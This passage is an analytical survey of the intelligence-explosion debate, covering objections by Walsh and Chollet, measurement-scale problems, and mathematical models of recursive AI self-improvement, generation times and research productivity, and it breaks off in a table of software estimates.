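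Walsh is surely right about the dog, but it is a poor comparison for the machine that begins Good's loop, which already designs machines better than people do. Speed matters a great deal for such a machine. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did over several years. It would hardly matter whether we called that being more intelligent or just faster.

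Faster thinking helps less when the thinker has to wait for new information. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) imagines speeding up an agent but not its surroundings. The agent has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve. But the world now seems slower to the agent, so it gets less new information for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. If so, a million years of subjective thought about one day's experimental results would be worth much less than a million years of research.

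Walsh next objects that human intelligence is one range on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, not a special threshold. Advocates rarely say whether a machine must surpass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. If they answer that people are special because they can design intelligence, Walsh thinks they are assuming that people are clever enough to start the process, which is what they need to prove.

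Yampolskiy replies with the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the same functions as a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. This would make human intelligence a real boundary. But a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory is also universal in this sense, and nobody expected one to start an intelligence explosion.

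Bostrom's ratio suggests a better reply, that the important threshold is the point at which machines contribute as much to AI research as people do. That point doesn't depend on the abilities of the average person, and machines need not reach it when they reach human-level ability in everything else. It is a threshold only because human researchers supply most of the effort until then. After that, the machines' own abilities would be the main influence on the pace of progress, but the pace could still go up or down.

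Another objection, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Learning to recognize speech does not teach a system to improve its learning algorithm. Most people also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning. Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that drives modern AI, had not improved itself at all, and that people had made every advance in the algorithms.

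That is no longer true. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists cases in which AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of neural networks, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. The comparison with people was also weaker than Walsh thought. Nobody can rewrite their own brain, but engineers can copy software, edit it and test thousands of variations. Yampolskiy lists these among the advantages of machines, and adds that a superintelligent system would by definition also be better than people at AI research. He still calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's, because nobody knows whether intelligence can keep improving this way.

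Walsh's distinction survives in a narrower form. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains have been greatest where a computer can check the answer automatically, because developers can then reward a model for every correct result. This is possible for programming but not for choosing a research question. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. People who had written the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed and made poor use of feedback. This is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 were much better at carrying out research than at directing it, but weak evidence that they will stay that way, because AI has overcome many such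 weaknesses within a year or two.

### Chollet on environment and culture

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, attacks Good's argument differently in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", starting from what intelligence is. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he argues that because none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own, no single human brain can. The same reasoning shows that no single brain can design an airliner, but people build them by working together and using what earlier generations learned, and they build AI in the same way.

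Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that nearly all of those possible problems have no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns. His example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule starts with no knowledge of the coin but soon predicts well whatever the bias is, and on a fair coin it does only slightly worse than assuming the coin is fair. A person can also learn patterns the rule would miss, such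 as strictly alternating heads and tails. Yudkowsky is clearly right that generality comes in degrees and that a machine could have more of it than people do.

Chollet's best argument is that most of our problem-solving ability is stored in our culture. In his own summary of the essay, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture. He says children who grow up without that culture never acquire language or other normal human abilities. Today, Chollet writes, "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". If that is right, a better brain in the same environment would not achieve much more.

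The 2018 paper *The intelligence explosion revisited* reserves "intelligence" for what an individual mind can do and uses "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems, for example with tools. A modern engineer probably doesn't have a much better brain than a Roman one, but can do far more. Good's loop is about intelligence, while the power to transform the world is mostly techne, which whole societies have accumulated.

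Chalmers and Yudkowsky reply that machines can have a culture too. Chalmers points out that developers could give an AI a body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Yudkowsky's example is the board game Go, in which human players depend on centuries of accumulated knowledge. AlphaGo began with a large store of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any person.

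Go is an unusually easy case, however, because a computer can quickly play millions of games and the rules settle who has won. Self-play cannot reveal how a new drug affects the liver or whether a new chip works. AlphaGo Zero shows that machines can do without human culture where they can easily generate their own experience. Elsewhere, Chollet's bottleneck still limits the speed of the loop, though it does not prove that the loop is impossible.

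Chollet seems to accept this. In his AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but argues that it is typically not explosive, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This claim is more defensible than the one in his essay's title.

### The problem of scale

All these arguments treat intelligence as a number. The proportionality thesis refers to increases of 10 percent, and Bostrom's equation multiplies intelligence by itself. But intelligence has no agreed unit, and it is not clear that a single number could measure it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI intelligence is not a single linear quantity, so that a system can be outstanding in general and still fail at something obvious, or do very well on an IQ test without being broadly capable.

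Chalmers tries to avoid the problem by replacing intelligence with any ability that helps create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. If better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still, programming ability will explode, and so will any other abilities that go along with it. This helps, because people can at least test programming ability. But it limits the conclusion, since Chalmers concedes that he doesn't know how many of the abilities we care about would increase along with programming ability. It is also still unclear what it means to be 10 percent better at programming.

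Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they could still disagree about which numbers to assign them. Ord illustrates this with chess. Players' Elo ratings depend on whom they beat. A 400-point lead means the stronger player has odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale, on which adding points multiplies the odds. A chess program that gains 50 points a year can correctly be described as improving linearly, if measured by its rating, or exponentially, if measured by its odds against a fixed opponent, which improve by about a third every year.

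Progress can appear to speed up or slow down depending on the scale used, so we cannot say whether growth in intelligence is a runaway until we have chosen what to measure. Walsh and Chalmers both acknowledge this and fall back on a scale that seems reasonable or intuitive. But there is no reason to think people's intuitions would agree about machines a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

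Ord shows that if a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, the curve in Bostrom's model would look gentler for most of the 18 months, but it would still reach infinity on the same day.

The problem of scale affects critics too. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and asks whether anyone believes that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Probably nobody does, and he concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly.

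For chess and Go, the line is straight because performance is measured in Elo. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a program's rating. Ten doublings multiply computing power by about 1,000, add 500 points and improve the program's odds against a given opponent about eighteenfold. Measured by odds, performance grows exponentially as long as computing power does. But it grows much more slowly than computing power, so part of Thorstad's conclusion still holds.

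The survey is also dated. It measured how performance had improved with added computing power under the methods of the time. Methods have since changed, and we cannot use the survey's results to predict how well a new one will perform. Weather forecasters, for example, used to depend on enormous simulations of the atmosphere. Since 2023, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten those simulations on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power for each forecast.

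Thorstad challenged advocates to name any plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet done so. Advocates can now point to the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organization METR. It tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. Ord describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster. This meets the challenge as Thorstad stated it, but raises the question of what a continued rise in the time horizon would show.

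### Scores that reach infinity

A score can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. If an AI system does one short job after another and gets 90 percent of them right, it makes a mistake about once in every 10 jobs. At 99 percent it makes one in 100, and at 99.9 percent one in 1,000. If it becomes perfectly reliable, the average time between failures is infinite. That measure has then reached a mathematical singularity, even though the share of jobs the system gets right has only risen from 99.9 to 100 percent.

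An infinite time horizon would be neither impossible nor surprising, and a pocket calculator comes close to one on simple sums. Ord compares it to the infinity that the first equations describing black holes contained at the edge of the hole. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates and not from anything physical. According to Ord, METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. If it became infinite, AI systems would be completely reliable at tasks of the kind METR uses, however long, but they might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

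Hutter found the same effect in chess. There is a perfect way to play, so we can give a perfect player an intelligence of 1 and measure every other player as a fraction of that. If the intelligence of programs, I, rose steadily and reached 1 on a certain date, the alternative measure 1/(1 − I) would go to infinity on the same date. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

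Hutter has also proposed a definition of intelligence in general, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Scores run from 0 to 1, so intelligence can't be infinite on this scale. A perfect agent, which no real computer could run, has the highest possible score. This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because nobody knows where people are on the scale. If human intelligence is close to the bottom, machines could far surpass us without reaching 1. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but says he cannot exclude it.

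Many recent models of self-improvement avoid these difficulties by tracking efficiency instead of intelligence. Efficiency here means how much work AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. It has a natural unit, since if a program needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. Ord points out that such models describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers keeps growing but each one is no more intelligent. He regards this as a cautious estimate of what could happen, since the workers could also spend some of their time making their successors more intelligent. But he warns that unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at everything, especially at work whose quality no computer can check.

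## What self-improvement must do to reach a singularity

Anyone who models self-improvement has to decide how the rate of improvement depends on the level AI has already reached. Most recent models use a power law:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability (such as efficiency), dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r is an elasticity, meaning that when capability rises by 1 percent, the rate of improvement rises by about r percent. In models of AI research, r is above 1 if better AI adds to the research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

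Ord uses this rule to work out which kinds of feedback could produce a singularity. The table shows what the rule implies if A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| r | Shape of growth | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 11 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 36 |
| 0.99 | Slightly slower than exponential | About 14,000 |
| 1 | Exponential | About 22,000 |
| 1.01 | Hyperbolic, infinite at year 100 | About 38,000 |
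| 1.5 | Hyperbolic, infinite at year 2 | None, since the curve ends at year 2 |

The doubling times explain the last row. When r is 1.5, the first doubling takes seven months, the second five and the third three and a half. Each takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. When r is 1, every doubling takes a little over eight months, and when r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

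Any exponent above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. Moravec (2003) writes the exponent as 1 + 1/n in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and finds that the singularity arrives at time n. It therefore arrives after one year if the exponent is 2, ten years if it is 1.1, and a thousand years if it is 1.001. So a model can contain a singularity and still predict nothing unusual for centuries.

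Assumptions that look modest can also easily give an exponent above 1. In an earlier model, Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = e^W. For example, a better algorithm might halve the work, a better chip design might do twice as much with the same number of gates, and a better circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make computers eight times as fast. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, so speed grows at a rate proportional to V², which is the power law with r = 2 and reaches infinity in a finite time.

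Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic, because new ideas often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effect. But much weaker assumptions still produced a singularity. One was that V is proportional to W², as it would be if both the power of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge. The singularity disappeared only when V was proportional to W, which is the assumption Kurzweil used. Whether the model reaches infinity or grows exponentially therefore depends on a guess about how knowledge turns into computing power, a relationship neither writer measured.

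### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

Under the power law, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the power law. In the general case, the rate of improvement can be any function of capability:

dA/dt = f(A)

If A is rising at a rate f(A), it takes a time of dA/f(A) to climb a small distance dA. Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

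t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral converges, meaning it has a finite value, capability passes every finite level before t*; otherwise there is no singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f must also stay above zero, since growth would stop at the level where f reached zero.

When f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so the singularity comes after one year. When f(A) = A, the time needed to reach a given level is the logarithm of that level. Logarithms have no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

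The rule f(A) = A log A is essentially the one behind Kurzweil's doubly exponential growth. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the time needed to reach a given level of capability grows with the logarithm of that level's logarithm, which also has no upper limit. Starting from 2, capability takes three years to reach a million, just under six years to reach 10^100 and a little over eight to reach 10^1000.

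A small change, to f(A) = A(log A)², restores the singularity, and capability starting from 2 reaches infinity in less than a year and a half. Moravec found the same boundary in 2003 and explored it by also multiplying by log log A, then log log log A, and so on. Each new factor makes growth faster, but a singularity occurs only if the last factor has an exponent above 1.

Ord thinks A log A could arise naturally. If A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits a little from the others' work, each researcher's output might be proportional to log A, and their combined output to A log A. But the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and any tendency for ideas to get harder to find, or for researchers to duplicate one another's work, could push growth out of it. If feedback were instantaneous, growth in this range would be of little more than theoretical interest.

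### When each round takes time

Each round of feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 meters away, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, though it seems to rise smoothly, because the sound has to travel that distance before the system can amplify it again. In AI development, the steps can last months or years, because someone has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

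If the generation time is fixed, there can be no singularity. Only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the additions are. Under the rule f(A) = A², for example, capability reaches infinity within a year if feedback is instantaneous. If each round takes a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It passes 10 trillion in the sixth year and keeps accelerating, but it never becomes infinite.

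In this example, the average doubling time falls from about 2.2 months in the fourth year to 1.1 months in the fifth and half a month in the sixth. Someone could easily mistake this yearly halving for a sign that a singularity is close. Doubling time depends on both how much each round achieves and how long it takes, and only the length of the rounds can show whether a singularity is possible.

AI companies don't work in neat generations. They run many projects at once, and some improvements come into use every day. The result still holds as long as every improvement takes some minimum time to affect later research. Suppose the minimum is a month. Progress over the next month then depends only on AI that already exists, so it is finite. Progress in the following month depends on the AI that exists by then, so it is also finite, and the same is true of every later month. Li, Gao and colleagues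 (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove that a fixed delay of any length prevents a singularity, both in a smooth model of this kind and in one where improvements arrive at random times. Growth in the smooth model is still doubly exponential if the feedback is strong enough.

The time needed to develop each new system also limits how much money can speed up self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. More chips and researchers make it grow faster, but each cycle can multiply it by no more than the reproduction number.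 If that number is 2 and a new system takes six months to develop, the effect can at most double every six months, whatever the budget.

Growth can still reach a singularity if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord proves that this happens if two conditions hold, and only then:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the generation times have a finite total, infinitely many rounds take place before a certain date, and if the gains add up to infinity, those rounds raise capability above every finite level. Both conditions are necessary, because only finitely many rounds are complete by any date if the times have no finite total, and capability stays below a ceiling if the gains have a finite total,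 however many rounds there are.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, and each round multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is capability at the start of that round. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. There is still no singularity, because the times have no finite total, even though the first 12,000 rounds take only about ten years. Now suppose the rounds are very slightly shorter, so that round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, and each adds only 1/n to capability. The gains keep shrinking and total only about 10 after 12,000 rounds, but capability reaches infinity after about a century.

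Anyone alive at the time would find the process without a singularity far more dramatic. Proving that AI cannot reach a mathematical singularity therefore does not prove that it cannot transform the world in a few years.

### Solomonoff's loop with a floor

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published one of the earliest models in which the rounds get shorter. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years with human researchers alone, and that it would double twice as fast if machines doubled the size of the research community. His equations are:

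dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers, and a is a constant that gives the four-year doubling time when c is 1. Spending adds machines to the community, and the larger community lowers the price of computing faster, so the same spending buys more machines.

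If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and the model reaches infinity in less than five years. If spending is a tenth as high, it takes about 11 years, and if it is a hundredth as high, between 21 and 22 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth in research capacity comes from falling prices.

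Ord uses a simpler version. AI does all the work of improving computers, and every doubling of their speed makes the AI think twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, and so on. The total is four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion. He then combines the two by supposing that each new machine is 10 percent more intelligent as well as twice as fast. After four years, there would have been infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would have passed every finite level.

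Ord's theorem shows that this result depends on the shrinking generation time. With generations of a fixed length, gains of 10 percent would produce only exponential growth. If the generation times kept halving, much smaller gains would be enough for a singularity, as long as they added up to infinity. Good's argument is about whether each machine can design a better one. Even if every machine can, there will be no mathematical singularity unless the machines also keep getting faster at producing their successors.

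Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and test new hardware. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so capability is up 32-fold after 46.5 months. The sixth doubling would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later doubling now take a month. At month 48, when the original version reaches infinity, capability is up only 64-fold. From then on it grows about 4,000-fold a year (2^12 = 4,096), with no singularity.

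The minimum generation time removes the singularity. It also ends the runaway, because each round still brings the same percentage gain and so the growth rate stops rising. But growth of 4,000-fold a year would still produce a millionfold increase in 20 months, and Kurzweil allows sixteen years for an increase of that size. A minimum generation time alone therefore cannot refute his forecast.

The length of that minimum matters much more. If no doubling could take less than a year, capability would grow about 500-fold in ten years. With a minimum of one month, it would grow by a factor of about 3 × 10^23. Both processes start with the same two doublings, and neither has a singularity.

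Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system capable, and rewriting it repeatedly would probably stop helping if the model itself did not change. Developing a better way of training models takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. Ord therefore expects acceleration to give way to fast exponential growth once generation times are as short as they can be, and this could happen long before AI reaches any limit on intelligence.

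This is a strong argument against a mathematical singularity, since any minimum time per round would prevent one, but a much weaker argument against very fast growth. Nobody knows whether AI could cut training time from months to weeks or days. If every round still brought the same percentage gain, each tenfold cut would make the final growth ten times as fast.

### What measurements can show

Measuring r cannot establish whether a singularity is coming, because the blow-up condition depends on how f behaves at every level up to infinity, and measurements cover only the levels AI has already passed through. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to A² until capability has grown a millionfold and proportional to A after that. Data from the millionfold rise would fit hyperbolic growth toward a singularity, but growth would then become exponential and no singularity would occur. If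 the order were reversed, the data would show exponential growth until growth turned hyperbolic. The conditions on generation times and gains have the same problem, because they concern infinite sums.

Even if the power law held forever, r would be hard to measure precisely enough near the threshold. In the table above, the curves for exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 all grow more than 10,000-fold in ten years and are still within a factor of three of one another at that point. The curve for 1.01 becomes infinite at year 100, and the other two never do. Measures of AI capability are far too imprecise to tell such curves apart.

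A rising growth rate does not guarantee a singularity either. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Many economic models would treat this as hyperbolic growth, because it is the only kind of super-exponential growth they include. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, both the rate and capability would be finite on every date.

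It can take a long time to tell acceleration from steady growth. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every useful improvement as it arrives and has to decide whether the rate is constant or each improvement makes the next arrive slightly sooner. Suppose that, if the rate is rising, each improvement raises it by 1 percent, and the observer knows this figure and the starting rate in advance. According to their formula, the observer needs to see about 70 improvements to be right 95 percent of the time, whether the rate is constant or rising. A rising rate would have doubled by then. Real observers have a harder task because they see papers and product releases rather than every useful improvement, and they do not know how large an effect to look for.

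Knowing that a singularity is coming would not make its date much easier to predict. In the model of Li and colleagues where improvements arrive at random, uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. If the exponent could be any value just above the threshold, the average waiting time is infinite even though a singularity is certain, because exponents very close to the threshold put it so far in the future.

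Burtsev points out that a large budget can produce rapid growth even when the reproduction number is below 1, while a loop whose number has only just passed 1 may strengthen too slowly for anyone to notice. A loop can also pass 1, speed up sharply for a while, and then fall back as the remaining improvements get harder. Burtsev would therefore measure how much each improvement helps the next development cycle, and how quickly research gets harder, instead of relying on the slope of a benchmark chart.

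All this limits what critics can conclude as much as what advocates can. Ord treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He suggests also tracking how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times could fall, and thinks governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. This seems sensible, because a measured elasticity gives some information about the next few doublings, which matter most to anyone making plans, and generation times are easier to measure than intelligence.

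The choice of scale causes less trouble, because a quantity that reaches infinity in finite time does so at the same moment on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm passes 100 when the quantity passes e^100, and a quantity approaching a singularity passes every finite level. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows hyperbolically to infinity in exactly a year. One second before the end, the quantity is about 32 million and its logarithm is only about 17, but both become infinite a second later.

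Growth that counts as a runaway on one measure of AI capability may not count as one on the logarithm of that measure, since taking the logarithm turns doubly exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. Two researchers who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether AI capability is running away. They would still agree about whether it is heading for a singularity, unless one of them uses a measure with a ceiling.

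### When the model breaks down

Like Kurzweil, supporters of these models do not expect anything to become infinite. Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that when scientific equations produce an infinity, they usually stop being valid as they approach it. He thought the weakest part of his own model was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because this had always depended on radically new technologies. He wrote that for technologies nobody had discovered yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

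Solomonoff still thought it very likely that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before his model reached infinity. A research community with that capacity could make a century's worth of discoveries in a year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, airplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all appearing within one year.

Sandberg makes a similar point about economists who choose their equations so that knowledge can never become infinite in finite time. They assume that a model has to hold forever, but a simple model of a complicated process might describe the present and near future well and fail later, when something it leaves out becomes important.

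A hyperbolic model can stay accurate until just before the singularity it predicts. Suppose capability starts at 1 and follows the A² rule, but with a ceiling at a million times the starting level, so that the rate of improvement is A²(1 − A/1,000,000). The ceiling prevents a singularity, but capability still grows 100,000-fold in almost exactly a year. The curve departs noticeably from the one without a ceiling only in the last few minutes before the latter would become infinite. Ord argues that a hyperbolic model might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability.

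Whether self-improvement would reach a singularity depends on where its ceiling is and how short each round of improvement can get. A hyperbolic curve cannot show either limit. Von Foerster's hyperbolic formula for world population stopped matching the actual growth rate in the 1960s, when the population still took more than 30 years to double, so it failed before it reached its explosive part. A hyperbolic model of AI could fail just as early, and supporters need evidence about these limits to show that it would not.

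Ord also warns that a one-time speedup could be dangerous even if growth never accelerated again. If AI made AI research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and safety researchers, companies and governments might have only a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond to them. In the power law, this change would multiply k by ten and leave r unchanged.

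## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them

Under the power law, self-improvement runs away only if the exponent is above 1. The most common reason for expecting a lower exponent is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Each further improvement then takes more work, and even a growing number of machine researchers might not keep up.

### Falling research productivity

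The best-known evidence comes from four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth that each researcher produces. If it stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially forever.

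Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, which held at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014. To measure the research behind it, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. They divided the total by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold while chips kept improving at the same pace, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

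Alternative estimates of the fall in research productivity range from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on whose research is counted. The highest figures come from counting only Intel, or only Intel and its rival AMD. They mean little because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, and its spending then grew far faster than the industry's. But every estimate shows a large fall, and so do the other cases Bloom and colleagues examined. Research productivity in seed breeding fell by about 5 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold without making productivity grow any faster.

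Research productivity seems to have fallen even more in drug development. Thorstad cites figures showing that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Stricter standards explain part of this decline. In 1962 the United States began requiring proof that new drugs work, and clinical trials have since become much larger and more expensive.

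Whether ideas have become harder to find also depends on how one counts them. Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements, and they concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" At a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold. Measured as transistors added per researcher, research productivity would have risen more than 150,000-fold. Percentages are the right measure for a debate about runaway growth, but the increase in effort was small compared with what it achieved.

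### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves call this problem the complexity brake in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. In a passage that Walsh quotes, they argue that the deeper scientists go into natural systems, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complex their theories become. Their main example is the brain. An extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) describes how closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, making the brain harder to understand.

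Allen and Greaves concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that the software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. To understand the brain well enough by 2045, scientists would have to make progress far faster than they do now.

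Kurzweil replied the same month in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), complaining that Allen did not seem to have read the 2005 book, since Allen's article cites only the 2001 essay and ignores the book's arguments. One of those arguments is that the genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain separately, so the brain's basic design must be simpler than its wiring suggests. This is a reasonable answer to the point about neurons, but it does not address the more general claim that research gets harder as a field advances, an effect Kurzweil's own equations leave out.

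Developers have since taken the third route, so the difficulty of understanding the brain hardly slowed them. This makes the forecast that human-level AI won't arrive by 2045 look very doubtful. But the complexity brake could still apply to AI research itself, if each improvement in AI makes the next one harder. To tell whether it would prevent a runaway, we need to compare this added difficulty with the extra research that better AI can do.

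### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published the standard way of making this comparison in 1995. Ord gives his equation as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The other two symbols describe the two ways in which research can run into diminishing returns:

- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.
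- β (beta) measures "fishing-out", the tendency for people to catch the easy ideas first. If β is 0, ideas do not get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce.

With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. Technology can grow at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. Jones suggested that the number kept rising in the past because better technology allowed the population to grow.

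AI could provide researchers much more directly. Suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures the efficiency of its software. With a fixed amount of computing power, C, the number of AI researchers is then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the same power law with an exponent of 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, while fishing-out divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth can therefore be hyperbolic even as ideas get steadily harder to find, provided that the number of machines looking for them rises fast enough.

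Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort and often write it as r. It is a different number from the exponent r in the power law, though both have their threshold at 1.

Moore's law is the most famous example of falling research productivity, but it is not evidence that λ is smaller than β. After about 21 doublings, it took 18 times as much research to keep chips improving at the same pace, so each doubling raised the effort required by only about 14 percent. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, they would easily have kept up, although the chips did not do the research and new chips need new factories. The implied ratio of λ to β is about 5, and even the 352-fold figure gives about 2.5.

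Figures for the whole American economy support the opposite conclusion. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3.1 if λ is 1, which gives a ratio of about 0.3. Each doubling of the economy's productivity would then raise the research effort required more than eightfold, so doubling the number of researchers would fall far short. Falling research productivity is compatible with a ratio above or below 1, so critics also need to know how fast it falls in AI.

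### Estimates for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated the ratio for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Of those in the table, linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, SAT solvers solve logical puzzles, and reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error.

| Software | Period | Estimate of λ/β | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
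| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
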